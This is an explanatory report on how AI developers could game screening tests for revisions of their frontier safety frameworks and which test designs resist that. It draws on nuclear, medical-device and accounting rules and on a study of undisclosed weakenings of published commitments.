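# How developers could game a screening test for AI safety policy revisions, and which test designs resist it

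## What is a screening test for safety policy revisions, and which parts of it can be gamed?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published account of how it will judge and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers revise these documents often. A screening test is a short set of questions used to decide whether a revision needs full review before it takes effect. American nuclear plants already sort changes to their equipment and procedures this way, under a rule that dates from 1962. The company that wants the change answers the questions, and an AI developer would probably do the same for its own revisions.

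The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks have the same structure. They name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk. They promise tests to check whether a model has reached one, and they set out what the developer will do if it has, from tightening security to halting deployment. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". All twelve frameworks include provisions for updating them.

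Developers have good reasons to update their safety policies. One, given by METR, is that they come to understand the risks better and refine their tests. When OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, it said it expected to revise the framework as model capabilities, evaluations and regulation develop. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a certain score on a biology quiz, then finds that models reach it by recalling textbook facts but are useless to anyone in a laboratory. Keeping the threshold would impose burdensome safeguards on harmless models and leave the dangerous skill untested. The developer would be right to replace it, even though anyone comparing the two versions will see that a published limit has been removed.

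Other revisions weaken a commitment by narrowing its scope, raising its threshold, softening its verb, reducing disclosure or making its consequence milder. Revisions also differ enormously in size. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. The smallest revision contained one material change, meaning a change to what a commitment requires and not just to its wording. The largest contained 86, most of which a reader could not have identified from the developer's own account. Sorting revisions before review is appealing because fully reviewing every one would take up reviewers' time with trivial changes and make developers slow to correct honest mistakes, while reviewing none would leave the large revisions to the developer's discretion.

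### The nuclear rule, step by step

The rule is section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59. Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses how the plant would fare in a list of accidents. Section 50.59 lets the licensee (the company that runs the plant) depart from that report, within limits, without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule determines who has to approve a change, not whether the change is a good idea. An industry draft, which Orenak (2022) returned with the regulator's remarks in *NRC initial comments on TIRICE white paper*, describes 50.59 as "not a determination of safety nor of overall acceptability" and divides the work into three stages: applicability, screening and evaluation.

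The licensee first checks applicability, which means whether a more specific regulation already governs the change. Security plans and emergency plans, for instance, have their own rules, which apply instead of 50.59.

The licensee then has to decide whether there is a "change" at all. The rule's text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as any modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (roughly, a job that the safety report relies on the equipment to do), the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation that shows the equipment will do its job. New analysis can therefore count as a change even if the hardware stays the same.

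Screening applies this definition. The detailed method comes from NEI 96-07, a guide by the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The NRC endorsed the November 2000 version. Under the February 2000 draft (NEI, 2000), a change goes on to evaluation only if it would have an adverse effect on a design function. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), an NRC manual for inspectors, states that under NEI 96-07 the magnitude of the effect is "irrelevant for the screening process". A change with both good and bad effects goes on to evaluation, and so does one for which the licensee cannot rule out an adverse effect. A licensee may also skip screening and evaluate every change.

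NEI's worked examples show how small a change can require evaluation. In one, a safety report states that a valve is locked closed. Removing the lock requires evaluation, even though staff would still keep the valve closed. In another, a plant wants to move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, which would stretch the interval between operators' mid-shift rounds from four hours to six. This requires evaluation because the safety report assumes that a broken pipe could go unnoticed for four hours before the rounds reveal it. But consolidating the eight steps of a start-up procedure without altering how the start-up works "screens out", the industry's term for needing no further review. So does transferring the power to authorise radioactive liquid releases from the shift supervisor to someone else.

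Size comes in at evaluation, where the licensee holds the change against eight criteria. It must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report analyses
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
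- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible an accident of a different type from those in the report
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses or to establish the plant's design bases.

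A change to the technical specifications, which form part of the licence itself, needs an amendment in any case.

The word "minimal" entered the rule in a revision around 2000, whose aims included giving licensees more flexibility. For radiation doses the NRC has put numbers on it. Let *c* be the dose that the licensee currently calculates for an accident, *L* the regulatory limit and *S* the lower guideline value that NRC staff use in reviews. An increase *d* is normally minimal if

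*d* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *c*) and *c* + *d* ≤ *S*.

The inspectors' manual gives the example of a fuel-handling accident with a calculated thyroid dose of 50 rem, a limit of 300 rem and a guideline of 75 rem. A change that raises the dose to 70 rem passes because the increase of 20 rem is less than 25 rem, a tenth of the margin between the original dose and the limit, and the new dose is below the guideline. If the original dose is 25 rem, a change that raises it to 65 rem also stays below the guideline, but the licensee needs approval because the increase of 40 rem is more than a tenth of the margin, which is now 27.5 rem. For frequencies and likelihoods, whether an increase is "minimal" is mostly a matter of engineering judgement.

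Each criterion applies separately, so a reduction in an accident's consequences cannot offset an increase in its likelihood. A licensee that makes two unrelated changes at once also may not use the cautious one to avoid NRC review of the other.

Finally, when an evaluation finds that a change needs no amendment, the licensee must record why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. These requirements do not apply to changes that screen out. NEI advises plants to document their reasoning for those changes anyway, and NRC inspectors can generally read it, but the changes do not appear in the regular summary, so one that was wrongly screened out is harder to notice.

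### The NRC's 2026 proposals

The NRC may soon loosen parts of this. On 1 July 2026, NRC (2026) announced reforms to reactor licensing, which Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* breaks down into 17 measures. One measure would change 50.59 in two ways. Licensees could use a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances and results of many accident sequences, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in likelihood or consequences. They could also make some changes to their analytical methods without prior approval if they use an NRC-approved programme for checking their models.

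Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, aimed to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The package was still a proposal in late October. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different rule, on reusing government test data, was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the executive order behind both rules.

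The risk-assessment route affects how much a screening test lets through. NRC inspectors are currently supposed to reject an evaluation based on the overall risk figure, because a fall in one term can hide a rise in another. If the final rule allows evaluations based on that figure, licensees will gain a new way to offset bad effects with good ones. How far they could use it would depend on the safety margins and layers of defence that the proposal also adds to the assessment.

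### The duties on AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act does not define "material modification".

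The closest the act comes to a screening test is the word "material", which divides revisions into two kinds. The section contains no questions for deciding which revisions are material, no reviewer and no waiting period. A developer can revise its framework, release a model under the new text and publish the justification afterwards, all within the 30 days. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This creates some legal risk for a dishonest justification, but a developer can still make a bad revision without delay if it justifies the change honestly.

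According to Zhu, developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. On this description, the Code imposes the same duty to inform for every update, so it does not sort updates into different categories.

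New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to republish their safety protocol after any "material modifications", a duty much like California's. The act was later amended, so the duty that takes effect may differ.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the Code amounts to a screening test. Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. That list would give whoever applies a screening test the changes to screen, but somebody would still have to decide which ones must wait. A developer could adopt a screening test voluntarily. SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they revisit and update their frameworks, including any criteria that trigger updates, and a screening test would fit beside those criteria.

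### A simple test and its five parts

To see where such a test can fail, it helps to have a commitment for it to work on. Here is one from an invented developer, Tarnfield:

> Before releasing a frontier model, Tarnfield will run it on a fixed set of 200 laboratory-planning tasks relevant to biological weapons. If the model completes 50 or more, Tarnfield will not release it until an outside reviewer has had at least 20 working days of access and has confirmed in writing that the safeguards work. Tarnfield will repeat the test every 3 months after release and publish each score within 30 days.

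Tarnfield also has a simple screening test. On the day a revision takes effect, staff compare the new framework with the version it replaces. Changes in wording alone pass, as does a rise in the threshold of up to five tasks. Any other weakening goes to full review, where people outside the team that wrote the revision must approve it first. The test has five parts, and each can be gamed with a different tactic.

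| Part of the test | Tarnfield's setting | Tactic that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance: how much weakening passes without full review | Up to five tasks on the threshold | Splitting one large weakening into small ones |
| Classification: what counts as a material change | Staff decide whether a difference is wording alone | Labelling a weakening as a clarification |
| Documents covered | The framework and nothing else | Moving the commitment to another document |
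| Moment of comparison | The day the revision takes effect | Timing the revision around a release |
| Baseline: what the new text is compared with | The version it replaces | Writing the earlier version vaguely, so that later weakening changes no words |

**Tolerance.** If Tarnfield raises the threshold from 50 tasks to 80 in one revision, the change goes to full review. If it makes the same change in six revisions of five tasks each, none of them does. The nuclear rule is somewhat vulnerable to this, because the safety report "as updated" includes changes the licensee has already made, and each new change starts from there. It is less so at screening, where any adverse effect counts, however slight. At evaluation, the fixed guideline value limits how far radiation doses can rise. In the fuel-handling example, after the rise from 50 to 70 rem, a tenth of the remaining margin would permit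 another 23, but the guideline of 75 leaves room for only 5. Tarnfield's test has no such ceiling. A series of small revisions can be innocent, as when a developer corrects a threshold slightly each time new test results come in.

**Classification.** Suppose Tarnfield replaces "until an outside reviewer has confirmed in writing that the safeguards work" with "following consultation with an outside reviewer", and its staff file this as a clarification. The reviewer can no longer stop a release, but the change passes because the test relies on the staff's label. In the parallel case, NRC inspectors are instructed to verify that changes a licensee has screened out as "administrative" or "descriptive only" left the design functions, controls and methods of evaluation alone. The dispute over replacement steam generators at California's San Onofre plant shows how hard such a judgement can be. Some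 clarifications are genuine. If Tarnfield adds that "working days" excludes public holidays, it settles a real ambiguity in the reviewer's favour.

AI frameworks also need a broader definition of a material change than nuclear plants use. NEI lets a plant reassign authority over liquid releases without evaluation because this does not affect a design function. Zhu counts a change of actor as material, along with changes in scope, threshold, obligation strength, disclosure and consequence. Zhu's list is the better guide for a safety framework, because much of the value of Tarnfield's commitment depends on the reviewer coming from outside the company.

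**Documents covered.** Tarnfield could move the requirement of 20 working days, word for word, from the framework to a handbook for reviewers. Staff may reasonably let the move pass because it doesn't weaken the requirement. A month later, somebody could change 20 working days to 5 without facing the test, because it doesn't apply to handbooks.

The nuclear rule has the same boundary. Documents that the safety report incorporates by reference fall under 50.59, while documents that it merely lists do not. A "regulatory commitment", which is a licensee's written promise to the NRC to take a specific action, leads to a 50.59 review only if the safety report contains it or if changing it means changing a plant procedure. There are good reasons to keep detail out of the main document, which would otherwise need revising every time a form changed. Legal duties can also lead a company to write more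 documents. OpenAI now has its Preparedness Framework and a separate framework that addresses Californian and European requirements. The company's stated purpose explains the second document, and having two is not evidence of an attempt to weaken anything, but anyone screening OpenAI's revisions would have to decide which of the two texts the test covers.

**Moment of comparison.** Tarnfield finishes testing a new model, which completes 53 of the 200 tasks. On Monday it raises the threshold to 55, a change within the tolerance, and on Friday it releases the model without the outside review. The five-task increase removed the whole safeguard for the only model it applied to that week. The timing alone does not show bad faith. Developers are most likely to discover a badly set threshold while testing a new model, so honest corrections will also cluster around releases.

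Under 50.59, the licensee cannot make the change until it has its amendment. But the nuclear system also has a time-based exception. Temporary alterations that support maintenance and last less than 90 days need no 50.59 evaluation, because a separate maintenance rule governs them.

A developer could game the baseline by making the original commitment vague. For example, if Tarnfield's had read "If the model completes a substantial share of a representative set of tasks, Tarnfield will seek appropriate outside input before release," Tarnfield could treat 50 tasks as substantial this year and 80 next year, and replace the reviewer's 20 days with a phone call, without changing the text. A screening test compares the old text with the new one, so it would miss both changes.

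The nuclear examples also depend on how specific the safety report is. The move to 12-hour shifts goes to evaluation because the report specifies rounds every four hours. If it had specified only "regular" rounds, a six-hour interval would also have been consistent with it. The report doesn't cover what operators do in severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, so NEI allows changes to those parts of the emergency procedures to screen out.

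Developers often use vague language for honest reasons. Microsoft's framework, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds as a way to stay flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is a fair description of the science, and nothing in it suggests a plan to weaken the commitments later. But vague language creates the same problem for a screening test whatever the motive. A reviewer could have objected to Tarnfield's vague sentence only when the company first published it, and there was no earlier version to compare it with then.

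## How often do developers' safety commitments weaken without the reader being told?

A screening test needs a list of changes to screen. The easiest source is the revision account, the developer's own published statement of what it changed. This may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions). In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how complete these accounts are. Across eight revisions, developers clearly identified 140 of 392 material changes, mentioned only the general topic of another 134, and left out the other 118.

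### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that have one. Of the 43 framework files, nine are replacements that a developer posted without changing the version label. Zhu also collected nine companion documents, which helped show whether a developer had deleted a commitment or moved it elsewhere.

Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, which gave 19 revisions to study. Zhu traced 12 of them for the main results. Another five came with a redline, which by definition shows every change. Zhu did not trace the remaining two, which were early revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

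For each pair of versions, Zhu looked for every earlier commitment in the later text, then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, which Zhu labelled retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A "relocated" commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

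Tarnfield, the invented developer with the 50-task threshold, could weaken its commitment along any of Zhu's six dimensions of material change:

- scope: it tests only the models it sells to the public
- threshold or trigger: outside review starts at 80 tasks
- actor: the reviewer comes from another team at Tarnfield
- obligation strength: it "aims to" wait for the reviewer
- disclosure: it publishes a pass or fail and no score
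- consequence: it releases a model over the threshold with a warning.

Zhu ranks obligations by their wording, with "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice as the strongest, followed by "aim to" and "intend to", then "may" and "consider", then "recommend". Zhu also counts dropping an item from a list as material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example", because the commitment still stands without the example.

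Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Suppose Tarnfield raises its threshold from 50 tasks to 80. If it writes "we raised the threshold for biological tasks", it has announced the change. "We updated our biological threshold" is a partial announcement, because the reader learns that the threshold changed but not which way it moved. If Tarnfield writes only "we refined our processes", the change is silent.

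Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partially announced and *S* the number on which its account is silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence and the lenient rate doesn't.

### How much the accounts left out

Zhu found a strict rate of 64% (252 of 392 changes; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and a lenient rate of 30% (118 of 392; 26% to 35%). Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text, because one changelog remark can cover a dozen commitments. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework and counted a section as disclosed if the developer had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

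| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
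| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | n/a | n/a | 65% |

The table is weak evidence of which company is most candid. Google DeepMind has both the second-highest and the lowest strict rates, from consecutive revisions. Microsoft's rate of 86% is based on only 21 changes, so its confidence interval is wide, from 65% to 95%. Elon Musk's company xAI has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions. If its 88 changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would be 71%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, partly because it has published more versions than any other company.

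Longer accounts did not reliably have lower strict rates. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to over 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had a lower one. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for word count). But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered, and eight revisions are too few to settle the question. Itemised accounts had a slightly lower strict rate than narrative ones (61% against 70%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

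California's SB 53 has not obviously improved disclosure either. The three revisions made before it took effect had a combined strict rate of 60%, compared with 67% for the five made after. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, but argues that the act should not have settled for requiring a justification, because a developer can explain well why a framework changed without listing the changes.

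Redlines disclose changes much better. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes them. As a check, Zhu traced the redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Five of the 61 commitments had changed materially. Four were weaker and one was new, and the redline showed all five. The company's changelog and version-history entry together missed two of the five on the strict reading. They included the topic of one but not the direction of the change, and they omitted the other.

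The redline marked 15 passages, but readers still had to work out which six were editorial and whether the two poorly described changes strengthened or weakened the policy. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### Do developers keep quieter about weakenings?

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Leaving out any single developer keeps the share between 67% and 78%, and leaving out changes that went both ways lowers it to 70%. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a regular grading of AI companies, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

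But the 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48% of the total. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened 11. These counts can't show whether a framework became stricter overall, because a promise to halt deployment counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting. This limitation matters less for a screening test that, like the nuclear rule, doesn't let gains offset losses.

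On the strict reading, developers failed to announce 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). On the lenient reading, they failed to announce the two kinds of change about equally often, with 61 weakenings (33%) and 16 strengthenings (30%) unannounced. The gap is wider on the strict reading because developers more often gave the topic of a change without its direction when it was a weakening (37%) than when it was a strengthening (22%).

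Even the strict result is less secure than it looks. Zhu's p-value of 0.022 comes from a test that treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog and authors. Zhu raises this objection to the same kind of test elsewhere in the study. Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids the problem, and weakenings were less visible in seven of the eight revisions. If the two were equally likely to be the less visible kind, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Four of the eight revisions also contain four strengthenings or fewer, so a single entry could change their figures a lot.

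Zhu considers two explanations, both from the sociology of organisations. The first is "structural secrecy", Diane Vaughan's term for how specialisation keeps each part of an organisation from seeing the whole. She coined it in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and leave out edits they didn't notice. This would explain why the accounts have gaps and why so many entries describe only a theme, but not why weakenings would be less visible than other changes.

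The other explanation, decoupling, holds that organisations present a formal structure to outsiders that differs from what they do. It predicts that a company would describe the safeguards it adds and say less about the ones it loosens. Zhu thinks the strict result fits decoupling better. The evidence for that reading is thin, though, because the difference lies almost entirely in the partial announcements.

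Neither explanation requires an intent to mislead. As Zhu points out, the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new safeguards. A developer that writes "we revised our thresholds" may be obscuring a looser threshold, or may assume that anyone interested will read the new text.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The model then coded all the entries three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 on which any run differed from the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes all of these models. Zhu, who held the hypothesis being tested, also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes.

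The two outside models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether commitments had weakened. They scored at least 0.92 on both questions on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced a change, partially announced it or stayed silent, scoring 0.59 and 0.60, below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change had been announced or only partially announced.

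The strict rate held up fairly well. On the shared sample, the two models produced rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, and Zhu's re-examination lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate is much less reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% in the re-examination, when Zhu moved 80 entries from silent to partially announced. It is therefore reasonable to rely on the finding that developers fail to identify most material changes clearly, but the share they omit altogether is a rough estimate.

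Nobody has run the same count on the safety documents of another regulated industry, so a strict rate of 64% could be unusually bad or quite ordinary. Zhu's figures are also becoming dated, since they do not cover the rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Constantin (2026) reported on in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### A second look at two of the revisions

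Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, independently examined two of the same revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the work, so the team could compare versions. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had less precise thresholds and vaguer monitoring, gave the company more discretion over when to update its safety arguments, and no longer named the councils responsible for oversight.

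Every change the team tabulated lowered a score, which makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. By Zhu's count, xAI weakened 17 commitments in that revision, strengthened ten and added seven, while Google DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened seven and added eight. The two studies agree that the main direction was toward weaker commitments.

Stelling and colleagues warn against reading too much into weakened commitments. A developer may tighten its internal practice while it simplifies its public document, or may have learned that the original commitment was badly calibrated. Without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell such cases from a real loosening. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an example of better practice, because the company explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. Yet on Zhu's strict reading, Anthropic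 did not announce 58 of that revision's 86 material changes.

### Edits without a new version number

Some edits come with no revision account because the developer hasn't officially revised the document. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file with different text under the same version label. Eight were harmless, such as Google DeepMind correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname and Microsoft repairing garbled text.

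In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that made two material changes to its commitments but kept the same version number. The statement of scope no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them, and the trigger for withholding a model now referred to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome". The new file also switched to American spelling and reworded several other passages with no material effect. That would fit an ordinary copy-edit by someone who did not realise that two of the edits changed what Meta had promised.

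Outside monitors catch some of these edits. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments, made with the Biden administration in 2023, from its transparency web page (OODA Loop, *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). If so, the deletion changed what the public could read without changing what Anthropic would do.

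The group also checks whether companies keep their promises. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Watchtower can help find cases, but it can't show how common they are because it has no count of all the changes developers made. Its operators also campaign for stricter rules, which may influence what they look for.

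### What a screening test can take from the developer's account

A screener can generally believe a developer that admits to a weakening. Meta stated in its 2026 changelog that its response to high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so nobody needed to compare the texts to know that the change deserved full review. The developer's account also gives its reasons for the change, which reviewers will want and a redline doesn't show.

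A developer's own account of its changes can't supply the complete list. A test that relied on the eight accounts in Zhu's study would have missed 118 of the changes. For another 134, it would have had only the topic, with no indication of whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. If structural secrecy explains the gaps, a developer that runs the test itself will have the same problem, because staff who screen the changes they remember making will overlook the ones they left out of the changelog.

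The test should therefore start from a redline of the old and new files. If the developer doesn't publish one, anyone who has both texts can make it, but the old text may not remain available. For example, the changelog of a separate Anthropic compliance document lists four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the document. Testers should make a new redline whenever the file changes, whatever its version label. Zhu's method of storing a digital fingerprint of each file would detect such changes automatically.

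Once the screener has a redline, they can check the developer's account of the changes against it. If the redline shows a weakening that the developer didn't mention, that is a good reason for full review, because the people who approved the revision may not have known about the weakening.

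## Can a large weakening pass as a series of small ones?

It can, if a test compares each revision only with the version just before it and tolerates some weakening each time. For example, Tarnfield, the invented developer, promises its outside reviewer 20 working days of access, or 160 hours at eight hours a day. If the screening test allows any cut of up to 5% from the previous version, and Tarnfield makes the largest permitted cut in each of ten revisions, the reviewer has 152 hours after the first revision, 124 after the fifth and 96 after the tenth. That is a loss of eight of the 20 days, and none of the revisions went to full review.

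Let *t* be the tolerance and *S*₀ the original strength of the commitment. The strength left after *n* revisions is

*S*ₙ = *S*₀ × (1 − *t*)ⁿ

With *t* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, about 60% remains. A stricter tolerance slows the loss without stopping it: removing 40% takes five revisions at a tolerance of 10%, ten at 5% and 51 at 1%. Revisions can also come quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four revisions in the 19 weeks after version 3.0 took effect. At that pace, ten would take about eleven months. (The pace says nothing about direction. One of the four, version 3.2, strengthened outside oversight.)

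Commitments without numbers can weaken in steps too. Tarnfield "will" wait for its reviewer, then "aims to", then "may", then "recommends" waiting, and a test that tolerates one step down in wording at a time passes all three changes. A developer can also weaken a yes-or-no promise gradually by adding exceptions. Tarnfield might stop waiting for the reviewer when the release is a minor update, then also when only businesses can use the model, then also when a competitor has already released something similar.

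### Four designs against the same ten revisions

A series of small cuts can pass because the test allows some loss and its baseline moves with every revision. A designer can remove the tolerance, fix the baseline, or keep a record of earlier losses. The table shows the results of testing Tarnfield's ten cuts under four such designs. All except the zero-tolerance design allow a loss of up to 5%.

| Design | When it first flags the series | How a developer might respond |
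|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance: any weakening goes to full review | Revision 1, at 152 hours | Ask reviewers to approve ten cuts that each look trivial |
| Fixed original baseline: compare every revision with the first version | Revision 2, at 144 hours | Seek a new baseline, for example through a complete rewrite |
| Running total: add up all weakenings since the last full review | Revision 2, at a total of 15.6 hours lost | Divide one commitment into several, each with its own total |
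| Rolling window: add up the weakenings of the past 12 months | Revision 2 if it comes within a year of the first, otherwise never | Wait out the window |

**Zero tolerance**, which nuclear plants use for screening under 50.59, catches the series soonest, but it only triggers a review. If the reviewers also compare each revision with the previous one, they will see ten requests for a 5% cut, each looking reasonable beside the last, and may approve them all. Reviewers therefore need to see the original 160 hours.

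A test with a **fixed baseline** compares every version with the original 160 hours. The second cut leaves the commitment almost 10% below its original strength, so it goes to review even though the cut itself is small. This design can miss a large cut that follows an improvement. If Tarnfield raises the reviewer's time to 240 hours, it can later cut it to 152 in a single revision and remain within 5% of the original. Also comparing each version with the one before it would catch that. The designer could instead raise the baseline each time a commitment gets stronger, though this might make developers wary of promising more.

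**A running total** gives the same answer as a fixed baseline for a single number that only falls. It is more useful for commitments in words, where changes can't be measured as percentages. A screener can count the weakenings of one commitment and send the third to full review, or count small weakenings across the whole framework, which would catch a developer that slightly weakens each of 30 commitments. The test's designers can choose whether strengthenings reduce the total. Keeping count when commitments are renumbered or rewritten requires a commitment register, which is a numbered list of all commitments, wherever they are written, with the history of each.

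**A rolling window** limits how fast a policy can be weakened, but not how far. If Tarnfield leaves slightly more than a year between cuts, all ten pass, though the last comes over nine years after the first. That delay gives some protection because AI changes quickly. But a 12-month window is too short for developers that revise about once a year, a natural schedule because California requires an annual review of the framework. Such a developer could make a series of small cuts that all pass without trying to game the test.

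### How older rules handle accumulated change

Medical devices show how long a chain of step-by-step comparisons can get. Under a route called 510(k), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, the predicate, which may itself have been cleared this way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of one artificial hip, the ASR, to 95 different devices. According to the paper, regulators had never assessed many of the earlier devices in such chains for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them. Even a voluntarily recalled device can serve as a predicate, according to Infection Control Today, unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found it misbranded.

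The authors, quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, say the ASR was "never shown to be safe and effective". Australia's national joint registry compared it with conventional hips and showed within nine months that surgeons were having to replace it unusually often. The authors think a clinical trial might have found the problem before the device was sold. The case is evidence about how small changes can add up, but not about anyone's motives. The devices in the ancestry differed in many ways, some better and some worse, and the chain could end far from any device with good evidence behind it without anyone planning it.

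The FDA guards against accumulated change when a manufacturer modifies its own product. Its guidance on when a modification needs a new 510(k), last revised in 2017, tells the manufacturer to compare the modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, rather than with the previous modification. If several small changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply again. However, this baseline stays fixed only until the next clearance, which is itself based on a comparison with a predicate. An AI screening test would have the same gap if a full review examined only the latest revision and then reset the baseline.

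Company accounts offer a cleaner example. Suppose a company overstates a liability by a further $20 each year for five years. The error added in the fifth year is $20, which may be too little to matter, but the balance sheet is now wrong by $100. Accountants called measuring the yearly error the "rollover" method and measuring the accumulated error the "iron curtain" method, and companies used to choose between them. Since 2006, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies, under Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 (SAB 108), to measure errors both ways and correct the accounts if either result is material.

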